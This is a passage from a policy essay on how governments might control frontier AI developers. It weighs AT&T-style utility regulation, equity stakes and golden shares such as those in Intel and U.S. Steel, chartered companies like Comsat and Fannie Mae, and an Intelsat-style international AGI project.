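The break-up did more for innovation in telecommunications. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting in AT&T's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 patents a year. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technical approaches. Patenting by AT&T and its former subsidiaries fell by about 24 percent, but their number of top inventions did not fall. The local companies could now buy equipment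 from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

But patents are a poor measure of basic science. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* argues that telephone companies outsourced their research after the break-up and never replaced it. Both accounts could be right, since an industry can invent more products while funding less basic research. Some of the competition that followed the break-up has also been lost. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 91 percent in 1984 to 48 percent in 1996, according to Columbia Business School's *AT&T's Decline*, but Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* finds that mergers have since reunited much of the old company.

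### The case for an AI utility

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares general-purpose AI models to electric infrastructure and proposes regulating them similarly. A 2023 Vanderbilt University policy brief by Narechania and Sitaraman recommends several public-utility tools, including rules against discriminating between customers, requirements that systems work together, and limits on owning businesses at several stages of the AI supply chain. A government can adopt all of these tools without protecting a monopoly.

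Copying the AT&T model would go much further, and the case for it depends on four premises:

- One developer can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can.
- Without rivals, it will use its slack to test models longer and delay dangerous ones.
- It will spend part of its secure income on long-term research.
- A regulator can make it offer wide access at fair prices.

The first premise, that AI is a natural monopoly, has some appeal because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. But *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that training costs are small compared with the market. It compares a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. It also cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months.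 At that rate, matching a $1 billion model two years later would cost $125 million.

Catching up in AI is easier than leading. Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and V3 cost just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made V3 possible, and South Korea's modest chip grants have not produced a frontier model. Even so, several American companies already compete at the frontier. AT&T was dominant before Washington agreed to protect it, whereas the government would have to merge or shut down working rivals to create an AI monopoly.

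Safety is the most attractive reason to accept that drawback. A developer without rivals could delay a model for three months without losing customers. But its managers could also use that freedom to build larger models, and they would have an incentive to do so because the price formula would give the company a return on new data centers but not on operating costs such as safety researchers' salaries. A regulator could add approved safety research to the rate base, though the company would then have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

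Foreign competition would also reduce the slack. An American in 1950 could not switch to a foreign telephone network, but an American business today can download a Chinese model that is only months behind the best American ones. To protect a domestic monopoly, the federal government would have to keep foreign models out of the American market, and it would still want American models to stay ahead of them elsewhere.

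Bell Labs supports the premise about research, but it is a single case, and AT&T left many of its inventions unused. A federal investigation in the 1930s found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. Goldstein and Salib expect a regulated AI monopoly to be less inventive than today's industry. Experts disagree about how AI will advance, and letting many companies try different approaches is the best way to find out who is right. A shortage of new ideas would hold back safety research too, even though having fewer approaches may appeal to people who want slower progress.

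Universal access is also much easier to achieve now than in 1934. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every farm, while anyone with an internet connection can use AI. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If a dominant developer refused to serve businesses that competed with it, a rule against discrimination would address the problem directly.

Regulators would struggle to keep up with AI prices. The New Republic described how AT&T's profits rose rapidly when the cost of handling calls fell and regulators did not cut rates. AI prices change much faster. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model early in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A rate case that took a year would set the price of an obsolete model. Regulators would also have to guess how long chips stay useful. If they assumed ten years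 instead of five, customers would pay less each year, but the developer would have a reason to keep outdated chips until it had recovered their cost.

Frontier AI poses greater dangers than high prices. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the new risks that the most advanced systems may pose. A price regulator cannot tell from a company's accounts whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and cheap, universal access to such a model would increase the danger. Safety licenses address this danger without eliminating competition.

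Price control would be worth reconsidering if one developer stayed so far ahead for several years that no rival could catch up. A price cap would then work better than a guaranteed return on capital. Under a cap, the regulator sets a maximum price for several years and the company keeps what it saves by cutting costs, so building unnecessary data centers would reduce its profit. The FCC moved AT&T to price caps in 1989. The regulator should also make the developer separate its model business from any products that compete with its customers' products. Free access to AT&T's patents did little for rival telephone makers while AT&T still controlled the companies that bought the telephones.

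## Taking equity stakes and golden shares

Unlike a price regulator, which limits what a company may earn, a government that owns shares in the company receives part of the earnings and may also get votes. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both want the US government to own part of the leading AI developers, though Trump talks mainly about sharing profits and Sanders also wants control. A stake might not give either of them what he wants, because the government's powers would depend more on the stake's terms than on its size.

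### What each kind of share carries

An ordinary share entitles its owner to a proportional part of any dividends and usually to one vote when shareholders elect directors or approve a merger. A non-voting share entitles its owner to dividends but not to a vote. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked for non-voting stakes in October 2026 when it signed letters of intent for $389 million of research awards to four companies. Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a $400 million purchase of preferred shares from the rare-earth miner MP Materials. They pay 7 percent a year, and the Pentagon can convert them into ordinary shares at $30.03 each.

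A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. A board seat lets the state see internal plans and vote on them, but American company law requires directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, so a government nominee can't simply follow an official's orders. A golden share lets the state veto specified decisions, however few ordinary shares it owns. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to protect some newly privatized companies from takeover.

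| Instrument | Money | Say over the company | When the company issues new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | Dividends and sale value | Votes on directors and mergers | State's percentage falls |
| Non-voting share | Dividends and sale value | None | State's percentage falls |
| Warrant | None until used | None until used | Usually falls |
| Board seat | None | One vote on strategy, and inside information | No direct effect |
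| Golden share | Often none | Veto over listed decisions | No effect |

The state's percentage stake can shrink over time because AI developers often issue shares to pay for chips. Suppose the state owns 5 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 20 new ones to other investors. The state then owns 5 of 120 shares, or 4.2 percent. If the new investors paid a fair price, the state's holding is still worth the same, but it carries a smaller share of the votes and future profits. To stay at 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion before the sale, the state would have to buy $10 billion of the new shares. Without buying any, a state that held 50 percent would fall to 41.7 percent and could no longer block an ordinary shareholder vote by itself.

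### The terms of the Intel deal

The largest recent American precedent is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, according to a securities filing (Intel 2025). The government had already promised Intel this money through two programs. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip program.

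The deal closed on August 27, when Intel issued 274.6 million shares to the department. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow, to release them as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the corresponding shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. This clause gave the government a financial reason to withhold payments whenever the share price was below $40. At $20, for example, it would gain nothing by paying $20 for a share, but it would gain half a share, worth $10, by not paying. Intel closed at $93.74 on October 27, 2026, so paying is the better deal for now, but drafters should not rely on a rising share price to remove this incentive.

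The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote as Intel's board recommends, except where the vote would harm Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. This voting rule strengthens the existing managers against other shareholders.

The warrant may influence Intel more than the government's votes do. It lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. At October's price, the government would pay almost $18 billion less than the shares' market value, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, so Intel has a strong reason to keep its majority stake.

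The government also gave up some control to get the shares. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that the deal removed clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grants. A clawback lets the state recover its money if the recipient breaks its promises. This was a poor exchange for a government that cares about what a company does.

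Intel's board had little choice about giving the government a stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to board materials in an unsealed lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The materials also advised the board to consider how the administration could help Intel, including with customers. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later urged other technology executives to include Intel among their chip suppliers. None of this influence appears in the share agreement, so someone who read only the agreement would badly underestimate how much each side can do for the other.

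### Golden shares in the United States and China

The US government got its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut promised investments, or shift production and jobs abroad, among other things. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* notes that the share carries these vetoes without any conventional economic interest. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) credits the government's new power with forcing U.S. Steel to reopen a unionized plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months. The golden share has therefore given the government more visible influence over U.S. Steel than its 10 percent stake in Intel formally gives it over that company.

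China's "special management shares" combine a tiny ordinary stake with a board seat. A state-backed investor typically buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary that holds important licenses. In 2021, one such investor bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Chinese government can already order companies to change what they publish, so the board seat is probably most useful for learning of decisions early and objecting before they take effect.

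### Counting Washington's shares

In November 2026, Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted 40 companies in which Washington had taken stakes under Trump's second administration. CBS News reported 41 on December 1 in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations had already counted 43 deals by late October because it includes the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that mainly invests abroad. The Cato Institute excludes that agency because Congress expressly authorized its shareholdings in 2018, but Cato does count warrants the government has not exercised and pending deals that might never close.

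No agency publishes an official list of the government's stakes. Roytburg found them spread across at least four agencies, of which only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. Some of the companies are private and file nothing with the securities regulator. Under federal budget rules, buying shares counts as spending, but later changes in their value mostly go unrecorded. The Intel stake rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. That $20 billion loss appears in no budget document, although a loss of that size in a spending program would lead to congressional hearings.

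Congress did better with the $700 billion rescue fund it created during the 2008 financial crisis. It gave the fund an inspector general, who reported every quarter, and a congressional oversight panel. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what recipients did with the money.

### The proposals for AI developers

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 to give Americans a share in the growth of AI. In June, Trump said of his plan for a stake in OpenAI that "pieces could be given to the American public," making the public a partner (The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026)). The Financial Times reported on July 2 that the company had discussed a 5 percent stake with the government (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026)). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over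 Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the proposal as a donation of 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wants other leading AI companies to give 5 percent too (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a gift of a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, and few companies give away that much without expecting something in return. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to reassure investors, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, that Washington will steer contracts to the company. Altman may also be motivated by generosity, but anyone designing such an arrangement should assume that the donor will later ask for favors.

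According to Wu (2026) in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chipmakers, to hand over a 50 percent stake, and it aims to pay every American a yearly sum. Wilkins and Tucker describe a one-time transfer of shares by AI companies that earn more than $200 million, and report Sanders's estimate that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. The government would also get votes and board seats, which Sanders wants it to use to block decisions that hurt citizens.

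Public reports up to early December 2026 describe talks and proposals, but no agreed government stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The chip designer Nvidia, which also develops its own models, may be closer to a deal. Trump has publicly mused about taking a stake in it, and Primack cites senior officials who said people should take those comments seriously.

Critics on the right object to both plans. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026) that a part-owned developer could use its government connection to win rules that keep rivals out, and that businesses might choose an AI product to please the White House. The forum adds that OpenAI's plan needs Congress to create the fund, name an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use the proceeds.

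The left is split over Sanders's proposed fund. Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, support a version of it because voters have no say over OpenAI's board. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also warns that a few rich people will control AI, but rejects the 50 percent stake as the remedy. Wilkins and Tucker concede that a timid government might never oppose the managers and that a corrupt one might use its votes to enrich the president's family. They expect Congress to prevent this by overseeing the votes, but Congress has not even required a list of the shares the government already owns.

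### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose government testers find a dangerous flaw in a new model, and the delay needed to fix it cuts the value of a $1 trillion developer by 10 percent. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion, enough to fund CAISI at its current budget for 500 years. With a 50 percent stake, it would lose $50 billion.

If the delay removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage to the public, it saves the public $10 billion on average. A treasury that weighed this saving only against the loss on its own stake would order the delay if it owned 5 percent of the developer and allow the release if it owned 50 percent. Officials don't make decisions this mechanically, but the example shows why a larger stake can make the state a worse safety regulator even though it gives the state more votes.

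Corporate income taxes also give the government an interest in profits. At the 21 percent federal rate, the Treasury would take a larger share of OpenAI's taxable profits than a 5 percent shareholder would. But if Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, the government can tax Anthropic's profits instead. If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain from restricting Anthropic and so have a reason to favor OpenAI.

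Who holds the shares can make this worse. The Commerce Department owns the Intel stake, houses CAISI and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. If it also held OpenAI's shares, it could raise their value by shutting down a competitor's model, and even an honest decision to do so would look suspicious. The president's own investments add to the problem. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's deal. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

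Equal stakes in every developer would remove the government's reason to favor one of them. The American Action Forum objects that government directors on competing boards would then manage the whole industry and weaken competition. People who worry about a race to release dangerous models might welcome weaker competition. But the government would still lose money whenever it delayed all the developers, and it would have more reason to protect them from newcomers in which it held no stake.

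### Acquiring, voting and selling a stake

A government can buy shares, convert grants into them, accept them as a gift, demand them in return for approving a merger, or take them by law. Buying openly at the market price is the fairest to other shareholders but costs the most. Converting grants needs no new money from Congress, which makes it attractive to a president but worrying to others. Intel warned in its filing that a court or Congress might later find its deal unauthorized, and that the deal could bring extra regulation abroad, where it earned 76 percent of its revenue in 2024. An AI developer part-owned by Washington might face similar distrust from foreign governments and customers. Taking a stake by law avoids doubt about the government's authority and treats similar companies alike, although owners would probably challenge a 50 percent transfer in court.

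The government also has to decide who casts its votes. Intel's terms leave most of them to the company's managers, which prevents political meddling but gives up the chance of oversight. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, votes on executive pay and presses the companies it owns to cut emissions. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies, so no single vote can affect its overall return much. A US fund with a few huge AI holdings would have far more at risk in each vote, so Kalash's proposal to cap or suspend the state's votes would suit it better.

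Officials should decide how they will sell a stake before they buy it. After the financial crisis, Washington sold the last of its shares in the insurer AIG by about 2012 and in General Motors by about 2013. It lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), but the rescue had a clear end. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' deal tracker, said on CFR's podcast that officials now give very little attention to exits. A sudden sale could frighten other investors, who might think the company had lost the government's support. A published schedule of small sales would avoid this. Intel's terms already require the government to sell through offerings to many investors, which at least prevents it from privately transferring the shares to a favored buyer.

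### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how little control ordinary shares may bring. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

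That leaves 49.9 percent of the votes for all the other shares. If those votes were split equally among the shares, a government with 5 percent of the shares would cast about 2.5 percent of the total vote, and one with half would cast about 25 percent. The founders would outvote even a government that bought every other share, and that government still could not choose most of the directors. The founders' control ends only after their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

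OpenAI's idea that every leading developer give the government a 5 percent stake would therefore provide money from Anthropic but almost no influence over it. A law like Sanders's could give the government real votes, but it would have to override Anthropic's charter as well as transfer shares.

### Whether taxes and laws do the job better

The claim that equity stakes share the gains from AI is partly right. Selling a 5 percent stake in a $1 trillion company would raise enough for a single payment of about $150 to each American, if the government could sell it all without lowering the price. Mallaby estimates that 5 percent of the 12 largest American AI companies, including Apple, would come to a little under $20,000 per American child. That would help a young adult, but as he points out, it is small compensation for a damaged career. If the government keeps the shares, it receives only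 the dividends. Wilkins and Tucker expect even Sanders's $7 trillion fund to collect only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. A $30 billion payout would be less than $100 per person.

A tax can raise the same money as an equity stake. A 5 percent shareholder is entitled to 5 percent of after-tax profit, so at the 21 percent rate the stake is worth about as much as 4 extra percentage points of corporate tax on the same company. Unlike a one-time transfer of shares, the tax would also apply to developers founded later. The one real advantage of shares is that their holder gains when a developer's value multiplies, even if the developer spends all its revenue on chips and reports no taxable profit for years. A public fund of non-voting shares in many AI companies would be a reasonable way to capture some of that growth.

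Equity stakes are harder to justify as a form of oversight. Shareholders normally vote once a year, while a developer may decide in an afternoon to release a model. A government director could learn of the plan in time, but would have only one vote and would owe a duty to the company. The terms of the government's stake in Intel would not let it see a safety test or stop a product. A licensing law would cover every developer above its threshold, including those in which the state has no stake.

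A golden share is the most useful of these instruments for control because issuing new stock doesn't dilute it, and without a claim on profits it creates no financial conflict of interest. But the U.S. Steel version leaves decisions to the president, and a similar veto over AI models would invite improvised judgments like those in the Fable 5 shutdown. Model releases should stay under a licensing law that applies to everyone. A golden share could cover decisions about the company itself, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, the transfer of model weights abroad, or an amendment that weakens Anthropic's trust. An independent body should hold the share and be required to publish its reasons.

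## Chartering a private corporation, as with Comsat and Fannie Mae

A legislature can charter a private corporation by passing a special law that creates the company and leaving private investors to fund it. This lets the legislature design the company, whereas a golden share gives the state a veto in a company that others designed. The US Congress used this approach for satellite communications in 1962, with Comsat, and for mortgages in 1968, with Fannie Mae. Comsat helped build a worldwide satellite network within seven years. Fannie Mae has been under government control for the past eighteen years.

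### What a charter can fix

Under ordinary company law, a company's owners can change its purpose, replace its directors or sell it to a foreign buyer. A charter can take these choices away from them, because only the legislature can amend it. If Congress wrote something like Anthropic's trust into a charter, for example, no shareholder vote could weaken it. A charter can also limit who owns the shares, impose duties to customers, grant privileges such as tax exemptions, and set up a regulator for that one company. In the United States, a privately owned company with such a charter, public duties and legal privileges is called a government-sponsored enterprise.

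The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* shows how detailed a charter can be. Comsat was to be a profit-making company that set up a global satellite system "as expeditiously as practicable," serving poor countries as well as rich ones. It needed the FCC's approval for its satellites' technical design, for any substantial expansion, and for nearly every new share issue or loan. The FCC could also order it to expand. The attorney general could take Comsat to court if it departed from its purpose, and Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal the charter at any time.

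### Comsat and the companies that owned it

The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes a struggle between public advocates and private businesses for control of satellites in 1961 and 1962. Senators who wanted public ownership filibustered until the Senate voted, for the first time since 1927, to cut off a debate.

The Act divided control of Comsat among telephone and telegraph carriers, other shareholders, and the president. Carriers could buy up to half of the shares and elected six of the fifteen directors, but no carrier could vote for more than three, however many shares it held. The other shareholders elected six more, and none of them could own more than 10 percent. The president appointed the last three with the Senate's consent. A later amendment (reproduced on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency) changed the shareholder elections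 but kept the three presidential seats.

The carriers had mixed motives. AT&T bought about 29 percent of Comsat in 1964, but it also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. If a new satellite moved $10 million of yearly profit from AT&T's cables to Comsat, AT&T would get back $2.9 million through its shares and lose the other $7.1 million. Rate-of-return regulation gave AT&T another reason to prefer cables. AT&T could earn its allowed return on a cable, but the Act kept Comsat's voting shares out of the carriers' rate bases, which stopped carriers from charging telephone customers for the shares.

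AT&T could act on this preference as Comsat's customer. In 1966 the FCC decided that Comsat should normally sell only to carriers, so the carriers chose how much traffic went by satellite. When the FCC approved a new transatlantic cable two years later, it made the carriers fill their satellite circuits at a matching rate.

The carriers did not stop Comsat from building the system quickly. The company launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, and the network covered the world by July 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. NASA deserves some of the credit, because it had already paid for the tests that proved the key design, a satellite that stays above one part of the Earth. Nobody knows how fast a public agency would have built the same system.

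The satellites that Comsat managed day to day belonged to Intelsat, an international organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members invested and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. Comsat represented the United States and at first held about 61 percent. Other members disliked having one country's company as both majority owner and manager, and an agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent.

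By the 1990s private satellite operators were complaining about competing with Intelsat, which had treaty privileges. In 2000 Congress passed a law that pushed Intelsat to become an ordinary company and removed the ownership limits on Comsat. Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of Comsat that year, and Intelsat went private in 2001. The 1962 Act had set no date for reconsidering the arrangement, so the privileges lasted until rivals were strong enough to challenge them.

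### Fannie Mae's unwritten guarantee

Congress set up Fannie Mae in 1938 as an agency that bought home loans from lenders to give them money to lend again. In 1968 it turned Fannie Mae into a shareholder-owned company, partly to take its debt off the federal budget. Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac, now bundle mortgages into securities and charge a fee to guarantee that investors get paid. Their early privileges included exemptions from state and local taxes and from some securities reporting, according to Inman's *Fannie Freddie government perks worth billions* (2004).

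Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's most valuable privilege was an implied government guarantee. Passmore (2003), in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and Value of Government Ambiguity*, found that most buyers of the companies' debt believed the government stood behind it. No statute provided this backing, and the companies' own prospectuses denied it.

Lenders' belief that taxpayers would cover Fannie Mae's debts was worth a lot of money. Suppose a lender thinks a company has a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year, and expects to lose half its money if that happens. The lender must charge an extra half a percentage point of interest to break even. If it is sure that taxpayers would cover the loss, it can drop this charge, which would save the company $500 million a year on $100 billion of debt. The company pays nothing for the guarantee, and the cost to taxpayers may not appear in any budget until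 the company fails.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2001 that Fannie Mae and the other government-sponsored housing enterprises saved 41 cents a year on every $100 they borrowed. They added $227 billion of debt in 2000, which at that rate would save them about $930 million a year. Because they chose how much to borrow, they largely chose the size of their subsidy. Including other benefits, the subsidy rose from $6.8 billion in 1995 to $13.6 billion in 2000, and to $23 billion in 2003 according to CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*.

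People disagreed about how much of this reached home buyers. At a 2001 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed on about two-thirds. Passmore's best estimate was that the companies lowered some mortgage rates by only 0.07 percentage points. Fannie Mae replied that the true figure was about 0.3 points, according to CU Times' *Fannie Mae disputes findings of Fed study* (2004). It had compared its loans with mortgages too large for it to buy, which also differ in other ways, so its figure probably overstates the reduction. Even on the two-thirds estimate, shareholders and managers kept billions of dollars a year, which they had reason to protect.

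They protected it by lobbying over their regulator. Congress had created a small safety office for the two companies in 1992, but required it to get its budget approved every year. In 2006 the office reported that, while it was examining Fannie Mae's accounts, the company had used its lobbyists to try to get the office investigated and its funding cut. A 2004 bill would have created an independent regulator with the power to shut down a failing enterprise, but Congress did not create a stronger regulator until July 2008. Until then, the law required the companies to hold capital equal to only 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed for other investors, so a loss of half a cent on the dollar would have used up that minimum.

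### Conservatorship and the profit sweep

The new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took over both companies in September 2008. As conservator, it had all the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. The Treasury promised to cover the gap if either company's debts exceeded its assets, which turned the unwritten guarantee into a contract. In return, the Treasury got preferred shares that paid 10 percent a year and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing, according to the Treasury Department's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026).

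The dividend was so large that Fannie Mae sometimes had to draw money from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012, just as the companies were becoming profitable again, the Treasury and FHFA replaced the dividend with a requirement that they give the Treasury nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that FHFA had not exceeded its powers and that the president can fire its director at will.

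Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K* reports that the company had received $119.8 billion from the Treasury and paid $181.4 billion in dividends, none of which reduced the Treasury's claim. Since the sweep ended, the claim has grown by a dollar for every dollar of profit Fannie Mae keeps, so the company cannot eliminate it through earnings without a new deal. By March 2026 the claim was $230.5 billion, which the Treasury would collect before other shareholders received anything if the company were liquidated.

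Fannie Mae had a net worth of $119.6 billion at the end of September, but its capital was minus $30 billion on a stricter measure that regulators use (Once (2026), in *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would probably tackle the ownership question in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller (2026), in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). FHFA's director has chaired Fannie Mae's board since March 2025, so one person now regulates the company, controls it, and leads its board. CBO's *Accounting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Federal Budget* treats both companies as effectively part of the government.

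### When the Constitution binds a chartered company

The US Constitution restricts the government but mostly doesn't restrict private companies. For example, a private AI developer can refuse customers because of their politics, while a government agency generally can't. For constitutional purposes, a chartered company could count as either private or part of the government.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1995. The artist Michael Lebron wanted to use a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a work attacking the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak, the passenger railroad that controlled the billboard, refused. Amtrak's charter said it was not a government agency, in almost the same words as Comsat's.

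The court held that Congress can use such a clause to exempt a company from ordinary statutes, but not from the Constitution. A corporation counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes if it meets three conditions:

- The government created it by special law.
- It exists to further governmental objectives.
- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

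Amtrak met all three conditions, since the government chose eight of its nine directors. It still won the case, because an appeals court found its rule against political advertising on the billboard constitutional. Comsat would have failed the third condition, because the president appointed only three of its fifteen directors. FHFA has controlled Fannie Mae's board since 2008, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2017 that the company was still not part of the government, because conservatorship is not meant to be permanent.

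Anyone chartering an AI company could therefore avoid constitutional limits by keeping the president's appointees in the minority. That would leave little protection if officials quietly asked the company to hand over users' conversations or make a model avoid certain opinions. The charter should impose these limits itself. For example, it could require a warrant before the company hands over a user's conversations, and require the company to publish any official request to change what a model says.

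### A charter for a frontier AI company

The table sketches a charter that borrows from Comsat and tries to avoid what went wrong at Fannie Mae.

| Clause | Term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop and supply frontier models, putting safety before speed | Comsat, without the instruction to hurry |
| Board | Twelve directors elected by shareholders and three appointed by the president, who owe a duty to the public | Comsat, with the duty added |
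| Ownership | No holder above 10 percent; no voting shares for chip suppliers, cloud companies or rival developers | Comsat's limit, tightened because of AT&T's conflict |
| Access | Equal terms for customers, except where the regulator restricts a dangerous ability | Comsat, with the exception added |
| Borrowing | High minimum capital, and debt that turns into shares if the company fails | Guards against an unwritten guarantee |
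| Privileges | A yearly published estimate of their value, and a fee to match | Guards against a hidden subsidy |
| Regulator | A separate agency, funded by a levy, that can close the company | Guards against Fannie Mae's weak early regulator |
| Lobbying | Prompt publication of every contact with Congress about the regulator | Guards against Fannie Mae's lobbying |
| Failure | A price for public support and an end date, both set in advance | Guards against endless conservatorship |
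| Renewal | Congress may amend the charter at any time and must renew it after ten years | Comsat, with the deadline added |

The borrowing clause would be the hardest to make work. A sentence denying any government guarantee would achieve little, since Fannie Mae's prospectuses contained one and investors expected a rescue anyway. Debt that converts into shares if the company gets into trouble is better, because its owners know they could lose money and will demand higher interest for the risk. But they will still expect a rescue if hospitals and banks can't run without the company's models, so the regulator should also ensure that customers can switch to another supplier.

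Lenders could come to expect the government to rescue an AI company even without a charter. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips, then withdrew the remark. A charter would strengthen lenders' expectation of a rescue by marking one company as the government's choice.

Comsat is a flawed precedent for AI. It entered a market with no established satellite operators, but Congress would have to charter an existing AI developer, merge several, or start a new one that would be far behind the others. Comsat raised about $200 million in 1964, roughly $2 billion in today's money, which would not keep a company at the AI frontier for long. Regulators could judge a satellite from its design, as they can a nuclear reactor, but they can't judge an AI model that way. A charter would also bind only one company, so Congress would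 still need a licensing law for the others. A charter makes most sense for a job that private developers have little reason to do, such as running a shared testing facility, and is a poor way to control an industry that already exists.

### Intelsat as a model for an international project

Published proposals for AI have drawn more on Intelsat than on Comsat's domestic charter. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers how to design an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others had used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a closer match because people will use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or pure science.

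*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) turns this into a concrete design, which MacAskill calls work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote according to their shares, with the United States holding 52 percent. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of the chips and model weights among themselves. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

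A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project with many member countries could hardly keep the technology from spreading. Intelsat is of little help on this problem because its members wanted satellite service to spread, and a stolen satellite design would have harmed few people. Splitting the model's weights so that no country holds a full copy would help, but every member's engineers would still learn how to train the model.

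The American majority may also be unstable. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone, so only the divided control of chips and weights would limit its power. If its partners insisted on a real say, as Intelsat's did, the United States might lose its majority within a decade and have less reason to stay.

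## Hiring a contractor to run a public laboratory

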